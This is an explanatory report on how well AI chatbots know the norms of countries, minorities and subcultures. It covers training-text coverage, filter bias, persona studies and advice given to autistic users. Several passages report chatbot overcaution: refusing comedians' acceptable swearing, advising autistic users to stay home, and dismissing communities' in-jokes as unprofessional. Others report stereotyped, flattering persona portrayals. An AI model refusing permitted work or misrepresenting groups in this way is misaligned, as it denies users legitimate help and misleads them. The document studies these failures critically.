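The 90-society study can't show whether the chatbots did badly because they lack the knowledge or because they fail to use it when asked for a number. Eriksson and colleagues tried two other forms of the question, one asking directly how appropriate the act is in the named society and one using a scale from 0 to 100. Compression remained in every case. The researchers didn't let the models search the web or ask them to set out a country's customs before estimating. GPT-5 and Gemini, which did some reasoning before each answer, had the two highest correlations across societies. Reasoning may help, but four models that differ in many other ways are too few to tell.

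Wording clearly matters in some tests. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions about values to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Chinese model, Qwen3. They tried three wordings: saying that the user came from a certain country, telling the model to answer as a person from there, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer. Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three. Asking for a prediction cut the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and people's answers by about a fifth, while mentioning the user's country cut it by only 2%. The improvement was greatest on prominent subjects such as religion and gender roles, much as the 90-society study found for kissing and flirting.

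This supports asking "What would most people in Jordan think?" rather than "I'm from Jordan, is this rude?" But asking that way wouldn't improve the results on manners, because Eriksson and colleagues had already asked for predictions.

Wang's study gives a more extreme example of a bad question. When the prompt gave a range of numbers without saying what the ends meant, the model often ranked countries in reverse order on questions where a high number meant "less". Labelling the ends in words mostly fixed the problem. Eriksson and colleagues labelled both ends of their scale, so the same mistake is unlikely to explain their findings.

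Wang also estimated each country's answers without AI, by averaging those of other countries in its region. These estimates were more accurate than the model's on 41 of the 42 questions. The models were far smaller than commercial chatbots, which might do better. Wang suggests that a model picks up what people publicly say about a country, which may differ from what its residents say about themselves. The model was accurate on trust in the police, which journalists and academics often compare between countries, but not on how safe people feel walking home after dark.

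The best evidence that knowledge was the problem, at least in older models, comes from etiquette. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 2,633 short stories based on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian guide to the customs of 75 countries. In one story, a dinner guest finishes everything on his plate. According to the guide, this is a mistake in Egypt, where leaving a little shows that the host provided plenty. Models had to say whether the behaviour was acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The best models were right 51% to 56% of the time when told only the country, but GPT-4 reached 88% when told the relevant rule, so it could usually apply a custom that it had failed to recall.

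The models did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones, and they were weak on gifts, where the rules can specify the number and colour of what to bring. The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others of that period, and current chatbots may well know far more of the Cultural Atlas. But even a perfect score would only show that a model knows the customs someone thought worth writing down. Much of the 90-society survey concerned acts like talking and reading a newspaper, which a guide to foreign customs has little reason to mention.

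## Whose writing is missing from the training text?

A model can learn a community's customs from text only if people wrote about them, published the writing openly and did so often enough. A crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, must also have found the writing, and developers must have kept it when they discarded most of what the crawler collected. Small communities can lose text at each of these steps, though a few write so much that they are overrepresented.

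The leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't publish the text they train on, so most of what follows is inference from collections that anyone can inspect. Many of these come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied public web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study that found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. The companies' own collections are probably broadly similar to the open ones, but companies can license text that no public crawler reaches, and outsiders can't check how they filter it.

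### Talk that never becomes a public page

About a quarter of the world's people don't use the internet, and many users mostly read, watch and chat. *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek* (Wang, Tang and He, 2025) names factory and farm workers as people who leave little text online, but gives no figures. When parents teach manners by correcting a child at the table, they may leave no text for a model to learn from.

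Crawl statistics give a rough measure of how little some large populations publish. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, repeats Common Crawl's official language shares for a crawl from August 2026. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, accounts for 0.0127% of the pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, accounts for 0.0046%. In a crawl of two billion pages, that would be about 250,000 pages in Gujarati and 90,000 in Amharic. Eight languages, including Cherokee, Kashmiri and Swati, had shares that round to zero.

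Some of that text may exist but go unrecognised. Vaughan (2025), an engineer at Common Crawl, writes that its language detector can identify 160 languages, whereas people speak about 7,000. A page in any other language gets the wrong label or none. Many speakers of small languages also write in a bigger one, so a language's share of the text isn't the same as its speakers' share.

Some groups write a lot but keep their writing off the web. Many Old Order Amish communities restrict internet use and exchange news through letters in *The Budget*, a printed weekly. Tourists, novelists and former members therefore probably write much of the web's text about the Amish.

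Other communities are online but not in public. A WhatsApp group for parents at a religious school, or an invitation-only Discord server for a music scene, may be full of exchanges that reveal a norm, such as a newcomer's blunder and the replies to it, but a public crawler can't access them. Nobody outside can count these exchanges, but there must be an enormous number of them. People send more messages to ChatGPT alone in a day than a monthly web crawl contains pages, although a page is usually much longer.

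### What the crawler reaches

The crawl that Common Crawl (2026) published for February 2026 contains 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts, which correspond roughly to websites. These are not a random sample. To decide what to copy first, the crawler relies partly on a measure called harmonic centrality, which is higher for sites that are easy to reach by following links. For a site x, it is

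H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

where the sum covers every other site y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. Suppose that 1,000 websites link directly to a newspaper. They add 1,000 to its score. If the only link to a birdwatching club's site comes from a blog that nobody links to, the club scores 1. A single link from the newspaper would add 501 to the club's score: 1 for the newspaper itself and 1/2 for each of the 1,000 sites behind it. A community's chance of being in the crawl therefore depends heavily on whether prominent outsiders link to it.

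Website owners can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and Common Crawl's crawler complies. Common Crawl cites a 2025 paper in which respecting such requests barely reduced models' general knowledge. That result is plausible for facts that appear on thousands of sites, but it offers less reassurance about the customs of a community whose only forum has opted out.

How much of the web is in English depends on what one counts. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, from a group that studies linguistic diversity online, estimates that 20% of web pages were in English and 19% in Chinese in April 2026. Counting only the million most visited websites lowers its figure for Chinese to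 under 3% and for Hindi from 3.8% to 0.75%, and raises its figure for English slightly.

Even English-language pages come disproportionately from a few countries. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection that Google built from Common Crawl's April 2019 copy of the web. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of 175,000 web addresses. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 0.03% as many as the United States. The real gap in authorship is smaller, because Nigerian writers may well use American hosting companies, but a great many would have to do so to close it.

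### How filters work

Most of a raw crawl is of little use for training, since it consists largely of menus, advertisements, duplicates and spam. Developers therefore run it through a series of filters. To make C4, Google's researchers

- kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English;
- deleted lines that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark;
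- discarded pages with fewer than five sentences;
- discarded every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words.

Later developers added *quality classifiers*, programs that score each page by its resemblance to text the developers consider good.

Small differences at each filter can add up to a large one, even if no single filter looks especially unfair. Suppose a typical page has a 95% chance of surviving each of four filters, and a page from a small community has an 80% chance. If the filters act independently, 81% of typical pages survive all four but only 41% of the community's pages do, so the community's share of the text roughly halves.

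Language detection can exclude even people who write in English. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves on an "about" page, and ran ten common filters on another page from each site. When they removed the pages that one detector scored lowest for English, pages associated with East Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages contained foreign names that the detector misread. Others mixed two languages, as members of immigrant communities often do when they write to one another.

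#### Lists of forbidden words

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the word list. Using a program that estimates a text's dialect from its vocabulary, they found that the list had removed 42% of the documents labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled as white-aligned. Of all the identities they checked, sexual orientations had the strongest association with removal. The list contains "sex" and "porn", which appear in health advice and news as well as in pornography, and only 31% of the discarded documents fell into groups that were largely sexual. In a small sample of discarded documents that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating, subjects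 in which a community's norms are likely to appear.

The 42% figure is less certain than it looks. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same dialect program and had native speakers check its labels. Among C4 documents that the program gave a 50% to 60% probability of being in African American Language (their name for the dialect), the speakers found features of the dialect in 45%. Among documents given a probability above 90%, the speakers found those features in only 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The word list clearly removed pages labeled as African American Language more often, but many of those pages weren't anyone's ordinary writing.

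Deas and colleagues also measured how much of each open collection the program labelled as African American Language:

| Collection | Filtering | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Light | 0.18% |
| C4 without the word list | Moderate | 0.11% |
| C4 | Moderate, plus the word list | 0.07% |
| Main collection for Olmo 2 | Strict quality classifier | 0.02% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational pages only | 0.0009% |

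The collections differ in other ways, so filtering doesn't explain every difference between the rows. But comparing the two versions of C4 isolates the effect of the word list and shows that it was not the main reason for the shortage. Without the list, the dialect would still have made up only about one document in 900. Even the lightly filtered collection has little of it. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because transcripts of everyday speech are rarely online.

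A count of dialect text also misses much of what a community writes. When a Black American describes church etiquette in standard English, the description adds to the record of that church's norms but isn't counted in the table.

#### Quality classifiers

To filter web pages for GPT-3's training text in 2020, OpenAI used a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Pages that resembled the first group were more likely to be included. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

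Schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a score one percentage point higher, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. A school in an entirely rural county would score about 7 points lower than a similar one in an entirely urban county. Together, the characteristics of schools and their areas explained only 14% of the variation in average scores between schools.

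The subject of an article mattered far more. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about elections scored 35 points higher, and those about Christmas, clothes and holidays scored 6 points lower. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by another 5 points. People write about manners when they tell others what happened to them at dinner or on a holiday, so such a filter removes some of the evidence about every group's manners. Plenty remains for a majority but perhaps not for a small community.

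Page topics also explain much of what Lucy and colleagues found. They simulated removing the tenth of pages that each filter scored lowest. A filter trained on pages that Wikipedia cites removed 25% of the pages by self-described quilters, two and a half times the average rate. Another, trained on Wikipedia itself, removed about 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama". Nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, although the researchers had expected the polished text of organisations to score higher. Web shops, with their lists of products, did particularly badly.

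### What filters do now

Those audits cover methods from 2019 to 2023. The best-documented newer collections are those for Olmo, a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web pages for Olmo 2 were the 10% of an already cleaned crawl that a quality classifier ranked highest. The other six parts of the main collection were scientific papers, mathematics, encyclopaedia articles and computer code, so almost any record of how people behave at parties had to come from that 10%.

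Developers now choose such classifiers largely because the resulting models do well on tests. *Gaperon* (2025) hid questions from two exam-style tests among ordinary web pages, and the classifier behind Olmo 2 ranked all of them in the top 5%. Few people write about their community's gatherings in the style of an exam, so these classifiers may rank such writing lower.

Whether a quality filter keeps a page can depend as much on how the page is written as on what it says. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that reformatting documents to look like Wikipedia articles was enough to reverse the decision of FineWeb-Edu's classifier for about 7% of them. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality classifiers help mainly by discarding bad text, and that the text they keep needn't resemble the examples they learned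 from. They can also pick up irrelevant features such as length. If classifiers mainly discard bad text, that is mildly encouraging for an unusual community when the filter is lenient, since its pages only need to look unlike spam. When the filter keeps only the top tenth of pages, they have to score higher than most of the web.

The recipe for *Olmo 3* (2025) deals with part of the problem. Its developers sorted web pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, giving 480 groups that they could sample separately. A page about food can then be compared with other pages about food instead of with election coverage. The developers still decide how much of each topic to include, and a chatty page may still rank below a formal one on the same topic.

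Recent evidence also suggests that filters still treat groups differently. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on web text, and 13 scored African American Language lower than mainstream white English. Two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters for training text on sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, one of the four, the C4 word list, flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (those who aren't transgender). A list of racial and misogynist slurs flagged 3.5% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 5.7% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they aren't removal rates for all text about either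 group.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the figure would probably be lower for flagged text in general. It still suggests that these filters discard a lot of harmless writing. It is unknown whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic use similar filters.

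### How much text is enough?

Text that survives also has to be plentiful. Lucy and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nikhil Kandpal and others, which counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. Accuracy rose gradually with each tenfold increase, with no threshold at which a model suddenly became reliable. Obscure questions might be harder for other reasons, so the researchers also retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents, and its accuracy on those questions fell.

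Larger models did better on rare subjects, but Kandpal's team estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer well about subjects with few documents. Better training and larger size have greatly improved models since then, and a current one probably needs fewer documents. But size hasn't solved the problem for customs that people seldom describe. In the survey of 90 societies, GPT-5 could barely rank countries by how acceptable their people find talking or reading a newspaper, and the 2026 models had much the same weaknesses.

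A model may need more documents to learn a norm than to learn a trivia answer. The year of a battle is stated in nearly the same words each time, but a model has to infer most norms from many different incidents. It can get a community's rule right without any text from that community if the rule matches the majority's, but if the rule differs, a few hundred pages have to outweigh everything the model has learned about how people usually behave. The model is therefore most likely to get wrong the customs that a visitor most needs to ask about. A chatbot that searches the web can make up for some of this if someone has published the answer.

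### Small groups that write a great deal

A small group can still write much of the training text. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that an active minority of users produces most of the web's content. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that a relatively small number of people wrote most of Wikipedia. They also examined OpenWebText, an open copy of the collection OpenAI made from pages popular on Reddit, and found that 1% of its websites supplied 75% of its documents. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29.

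Filters can enlarge such a lead. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, a classifier trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to kept 43% of pages by game developers, over four times the average rate. One of the English detectors kept 32% of pages by self-described Christians and 31% of pages by missionaries. Model developers normally use such detectors only to drop the pages that look least English, so missionaries' real advantage is smaller. Still, a model might be better informed about evangelical churches or the etiquette of game development than about many larger groups. These groups' outsized share of the text also pulls answers about people in general towards their norms.

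Even a large amount of text may not describe how a group's ordinary members behave. L. Ron Hubbard, the science-fiction writer who founded Scientology, is among the most common authors in Books3, a collection of pirated e-books that developers have used for training. His books contain much more about his own ideas than about what Scientologists expect of a dinner guest. People who write constantly about their community are also likely to be its enthusiasts, officials or critics.

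Text in a community's style isn't necessarily written by its members. Native speakers of African American Language read C4 documents that contained features of it and judged that 51% were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a human, and others were posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the C4 documents that the dialect program picked out overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on C4 would have learned about Black Americans' speech partly from spam, advertising and songs.

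## What do chatbots say about the norms of a minority or a subculture?

Someone invited to a Deaf club for the first time might ask a chatbot how to behave there. These invented appropriateness ratings, from 0 to 9, illustrate several ways the answer could be wrong.

| Behaviour at the club | Members' ratings | Chatbot's estimate | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicking the lights to get attention | Nearly all 8 | 3 | It gave hearing people's norm |
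| Playing loud music | Nearly all 7 | 2 | It repeated what outsiders believe about Deaf people |
| Speaking without signing | Half 2, half 7 | 2 | It gave half the members' view as everyone's |

These errors have different causes. A chatbot gives the majority's norm when its training text contains too little about the group, or when it fails to use what the text does contain. It repeats outsiders' beliefs when outsiders wrote most of the text that names the group. The error about speaking is an example of *flattening*, or portraying a group's members as more alike than they are. Flattening can happen even if members wrote all the text, because chatbots tend to give the most typical answer.

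Researchers have mostly studied the last two errors by giving a model a *persona*, which means telling it to speak as a member of some group, and then asking it for opinions or self-descriptions. These studies show how models portray people, so applying their findings to norms takes some inference.

### Giving the majority's answer

Chatbots have advised LGBTQ+ users to come out to unsupportive parents, according to earlier research that Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) cite in *Not Like Us, Hunty*. Being open with your parents is ordinary advice in most families, but it can put a user at risk if the family is hostile.

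The largest direct tests of community norms use Reddit, whose communities have their own rules and vote on every comment. For *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 communities, including ones for historians, socialists and players of an old online game. Half were comments the community valued, with vote scores in its top 5%, and the rest scored below its 70th percentile. The researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini to pick out the valued ones.

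They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a random valued comment above a random ordinary one, so random guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.58 when given only the comment and 0.61 when also given the community's name and description. Naming the community helped only a little, much like naming the society in the 90-society study. A far smaller program trained on the communities' votes scored 0.74, so the comments contained evidence of what members liked.

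With a plain prompt, the chatbots missed more than 80% of the valued comments. The design of the test exaggerates this failure. The prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, which should make a model say yes rarely, but half the comments in the test were in that group. The chatbots also answered only yes or no, while the trained program gave probabilities. By a rough calculation, a model that could score 0.70 with probabilities would score about 0.57 if it answered yes or no and said yes to only a fifth of the valued comments. Still, the chatbots judged these communities poorly even when other prompts made them less strict. The misses fell by nearly 30 percentage points, but GPT-4o's score rose only to 0.60.

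Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that it often rejected short, witty comments as low effort, swearing as unprofessional and gamers' in-jokes as irrelevant. Among the historians, it favoured comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. GPT-4o was applying something like office manners to communities that don't follow them. The researchers suspect that post-training teaches models to confuse what people value with what is inoffensive.

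Upvotes are an imperfect record of norms, because they also depend on when someone posts. The comments date from 2016 and 2017. Most of the communities are built around a hobby or subject, so the results are better evidence about subcultures than about minorities.

Comedians made a similar complaint in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Love and colleagues, 2024), a study in which 20 professionals wrote material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard in August 2023 and at later online sessions. The chatbots refused to write some of the swearing and provocation that can be acceptable in a comedy club. Participants said this erased minority groups and their perspectives, since comedians from those groups often use offensive language to mock the powerful. They compared the results to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". All of them already used AI in their work, so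 they were probably more sympathetic to it than most comedians.

Models also do worse on smaller communities. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) drew questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. It gave each model a profile based on a community's most popular posts and asked which of about four replies members would prefer. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time and GPT-4o 39%, against about 25% for guessing. Accuracy was highest for popular communities and dropped for those with few subscribers. A shortage of training text would explain this, but small communities also cast fewer votes, which makes their "right" answers less certain.

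#### Whose view of the majority?

Even an answer about people in general may reflect some people's view of society more than others'. For *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) used 400 rules of thumb from *Social Chemistry 101*. A hundred American crowdworkers had judged what share of people would agree with these rules, choosing among five options from under 1% to over 90%. The researchers asked 11 models the same question. For each rule, they counted the steps between a model's choice and the most common choice in each demographic group. They averaged these counts over all the rules to measure the model's distance from each group on a scale from 0 to 4.

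All 11 models came closest to people under 40, to people who had never married and to people without children. Eight came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000. The other three, including GPT-4o, came closest to people earning under $30,000. The paper's conclusion about "younger, wealthier adults" leaves out this exception.

The finding about age is more consistent but also shaky. The crowdworkers agreed with one another no better than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of -0.032), so a group's most common choice may have depended heavily on who happened to be in it. The question was also about what other people think. At most, the result shows that models describe American opinion roughly as younger people do, not that they can describe younger people's own norms.

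### Repeating what outsiders say

A blind person who writes about immigration may never mention being blind, so a model cannot connect that text with blindness. Sighted people may well have written the text that does mention blindness. A model told to speak as a blind person therefore draws partly on how sighted people imagine blind people.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested this argument with 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender combined, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered questions as themselves (the *in-group* answers), and 100 non-members answered as they thought a member would (the *out-group* answers).

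In July and August 2023, the researchers then told four models to speak from the perspective of, for example, a non-binary person living in America, and asked them the same questions 100 times for each identity. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open ones, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. One question was what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. Others were about political issues such as immigration, or whether a message was offensive.

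The researchers removed giveaway words such as "woman" from the answers and used software that converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They measured the distance from each model answer to the nearest in-group answer and the nearest out-group answer. If the out-group answers were closer on average, the model sounded more like an outsider. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, including shared words and positions on a five-point scale.

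With six measures and four models, each identity had 24 comparisons on the question about life in America and 48 across the two political questions. The table shows in how many of these the model was significantly closer to the outsiders.

| Identity | Life in America (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

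On the political questions, models also sounded more like outsiders when they spoke as women (26 of 48) or as members of Generation Z (27 of 48). They did not tend to do so when they judged offensive messages.

When GPT-4 responded about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border properly and relying on sounds and descriptions. A blind person discussing immigration has little reason to bring this up, though a sighted person imagining blindness might well start there.

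This happens even to White people, who are a majority in the United States. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race, while other people do mention that they are White. The effect depends on who writes the text that names the group, so a community that outsiders discuss constantly could fare worse than an obscure one that wrote the few web pages about itself.

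The table doesn't show that, for many identities, the in-group and out-group answers didn't differ significantly. This limits the result, because when members and outsiders give similar answers, it does little harm for a chatbot's answers to be closer to the outsiders'.

#### Names instead of labels

People's names often appear beside their own writing, as bylines or usernames. Wang and colleagues therefore tried replacing labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. On the questions about life in America and politics, this often moved the models' answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups had said, though not all the way. Exceptions included Llama 2's answers for Black men, and names helped less for White men and women.

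Using names to signal identity is of little use for most questions about norms. A name doesn't show that someone is blind, non-binary or a competitive birdwatcher, and a user who wants to know what Quakers expect has to mention Quakers.

#### A later test with newer models

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 141 Americans to describe themselves, their average day, their values and their skills. They kept 126 participants after removing answers that looked AI-written or pasted. In May 2025, they gave the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. Each model impersonated every participant four times, starting with only the person's race and ending with a full profile with age, job and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 personas.

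The people's most distinctive words were similar whatever their race ("work", "people", "like", "time"), but the models' words differed by group. Black personas used "resilience", "vibrant" and "Atlanta", Native American personas used "ancestors" and "wisdom", and Hispanic personas used "heritage" and "abuela" (grandmother). In an example from Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*, a chatbot playing a 50-year-old African American woman brought up gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. Real respondents might mention one or two such topics, but they mostly talked about work, parenting, volunteering and health.

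The comparison is a little unfair, because the prompts specified each persona's race while the survey just asked people to describe themselves. But the prompts also specified race for White personas, and no racial word appears among the 15 most distinctive words for them, so the prompts can't explain this difference between White personas and the others.

The portrayals were flattering as well as stereotyped. On a measure of positive tone, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic people. A user who asks about a Hispanic family's expectations might therefore get a warm description of grandmothers and heritage, with no sign that it is stereotyped.

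### Making everyone alike

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the 100 answers for each identity differed. The models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure, for every model and group. When the researchers sorted the answers onto five-point scales, answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to fall on only three of the five points.

One of their examples shows how this could affect manners:

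- **The question:** What is it like to be a non-binary person in American society today?
- **The models' answer:** They often described the difficulty of having other people ignore one's pronouns, as if this were the same for everyone.
- **The members' answers:** One wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns." Another described misconceptions about who "qualifies" as non-binary in the first place.

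Someone with a new non-binary colleague could easily conclude from the models' answer that "they" is always the polite choice, but the non-binary participants' answers suggest asking the colleague. Even these answers probably understate the variety of views among non-binary people, since 80 of the 100 participants were White and 81 were under 35.

Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn from text, which rewards them for predicting the likeliest words. This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that 70% of a group's members would give one answer and 30% another, and that a model gives the common answer a probability of q. Its average penalty in training is

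−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives the common answer a probability q of 0.7. At a probability of 0.95, the penalty rises to 0.93. Training on text therefore rewards a model for matching the real split, as long as it can identify which group's words it is predicting.

Post-training is a likelier cause of much of the flattening. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it hides disagreement, and Wang and colleagues suspect it is why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave especially flat answers. But safety training can't be the only cause, because Wizard Vicuna Uncensored gave flat answers too, even though its makers had removed moralising replies from the examples they tuned it on.

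Making the output more random doesn't solve the problem. A setting called *temperature* controls how often a model picks less likely words. When the researchers raised it from 1.0 to 1.4, GPT-4 began to produce nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

Later studies used other questions and measures, so none of them repeats the experiment exactly. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also found less variety in the models' self-descriptions than in people's (1.71 against 1.91 on their measure). *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that non-binary personas described themselves in less varied ways than other personas, while male personas were among the most varied. On survey questions, however, the models came closest to real opinions when they spoke as Black people and were furthest off when they spoke as White people. A model can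 evidently portray a minority poorly and still estimate its opinions fairly well. This matters for norms because estimating what members find acceptable is more like answering a survey question than writing a self-description.

### Advice for a user who mentions being autistic

Some autistic people tell a chatbot about their autism, hoping for advice that suits them. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, measured how this disclosure changes the advice. They took 12 stereotypes from earlier research, such as that autistic people are introverted or uninterested in romance, and wrote a dilemma to test each one. In the dilemma about introversion, a tired user asks whether to join co-workers for drinks or politely decline.

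Six models helped write 120 versions of each dilemma, then chose between the two options ten times for every version. Some prompts included a statement such as "I am autistic". In other runs, the user claimed to have the stereotypical trait or its opposite, so that the researchers could check that the trait itself affected the advice. The researchers collected about 345,000 answers in total.

Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining the invitation 15.5% of the time when the prompt didn't mention autism, and 74.4% of the time when it did. Across the six models, mentioning autism made that advice about 2.4 times as common. Most models also became more likely to tell the user to stay home from a date, avoid confronting a stranger, or choose a favourite film over a new one. The advice changed significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. It hardly changed in dilemmas about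 meanness, honesty or low intelligence.

The models seem to have become more cautious in general when told the user was autistic. They weren't simply treating "autistic" as another word for "introverted", because then mentioning autism would have had the largest effect on the same dilemmas as mentioning introversion. The two effects were only weakly related, with average correlations between 0.01 and 0.33 depending on the model.

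Some change in the answer is reasonable, because a noisy bar may be more tiring for an autistic person. But whether the co-workers would mind a refusal doesn't depend on the invited person's diagnosis. The answer to "Should I go?" depends on both the user's needs and the group's expectations, so when it changes, the user can't tell which of them accounts for the change. "Would my co-workers mind if I didn't come?" is only about the group's expectations, though Wohn and colleagues didn't test that wording.

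#### What autistic people thought of it

The researchers showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One "really appreciated" the caution and didn't want a chatbot to push them into something that would lead to burnout. Another was furious that a model had discouraged someone from asking a person out, and objected that the advice "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody", which is a good description of flattening. A third said the advice "does not read like autistic advice for autistics", a complaint that it reflects outsiders' views.

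Several criticized bar charts of the models' choices more harshly than the written advice. One had assumed the reasoning was condescending, but changed their mind after reading that the model's explanation cited concern for the person's comfort. This calls for some care, because a kind explanation can make stereotyped advice easier to accept without making it better.

Most of the 11 interviewees said they would still mention their autism when asking for advice. One suggested asking the same question with and without mentioning autism and comparing the answers. Two of the harshest critics never used chatbots, so regular users may be more satisfied than the interviews suggest.

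The models were mostly small or cheap ones from 2024 and 2025, and they had to choose between two options. A current chatbot that is free to explain its answer might ask what the user wants from the evening.

### Answers that members have checked

Few studies ask members of a minority whether a chatbot has described their norms correctly. One that does, *Mod-Guide* (2026), had models explain whether online posts were insensitive towards religious and Indigenous minorities. An expert from a Hindu minority community reviewed the responses to ten posts and judged the information in most of them somewhat correct. GPT-4 gave shallower answers on its own than after receiving text from the community.

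One post involved the use of idols in worship. GPT-4 explained, without any added text, that a general criticism of the practice comes across as insensitive to Hindu minorities. The expert agreed, while acknowledging that a few schools of Hinduism don't permit idols. GPT-4 got this minority norm right, but it was probably an easy one, because people have written about Hindu worship for centuries and a general attack on any religion's practices is likely to offend. Knowing what a particular temple expects of a visitor is much harder.

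*We do use it, but not how hearing people think* (Huffman, Chen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 80 Deaf and hard-of-hearing people and interviewed 11. Participants said that tools like ChatGPT made communication easier and helped to bridge Deaf and hearing cultures, but that the tools lacked an understanding of Deaf culture. Chatbots may therefore be more useful to a Deaf person in a hearing office than to a hearing person at a Deaf club. The study didn't score individual chatbot answers, so it can't show how often a chatbot would get the norms of a Deaf club wrong.

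In Bangladesh, researchers gave models personas based on religion, gender and political affiliation, and all the models did much worse than people from those groups (*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, 2025). In *TALES* (2025), people from across India examined stories that models had written about their cultures, and found that the models often misrepresented practices, norms and food. When the researchers asked direct questions about the same cultures, the models showed more knowledge than they had used in the stories. This is mildly encouraging for someone who asks about a custom directly, and it means that a bad story or persona doesn't prove that a model lacks the facts.

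Lin and Wei found a similar gap on Reddit. When they showed GPT-4o a post, several replies and each reply's popularity, it picked the right community from a list 84% of the time. Yet it predicted the preferred reply only 39% of the time. Models may contain more information about communities than they use in their predictions. However, a post's topic can reveal the community without any information about its norms. For example, a question about a dragon in a particular game points to that game's players.

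#### The missing test

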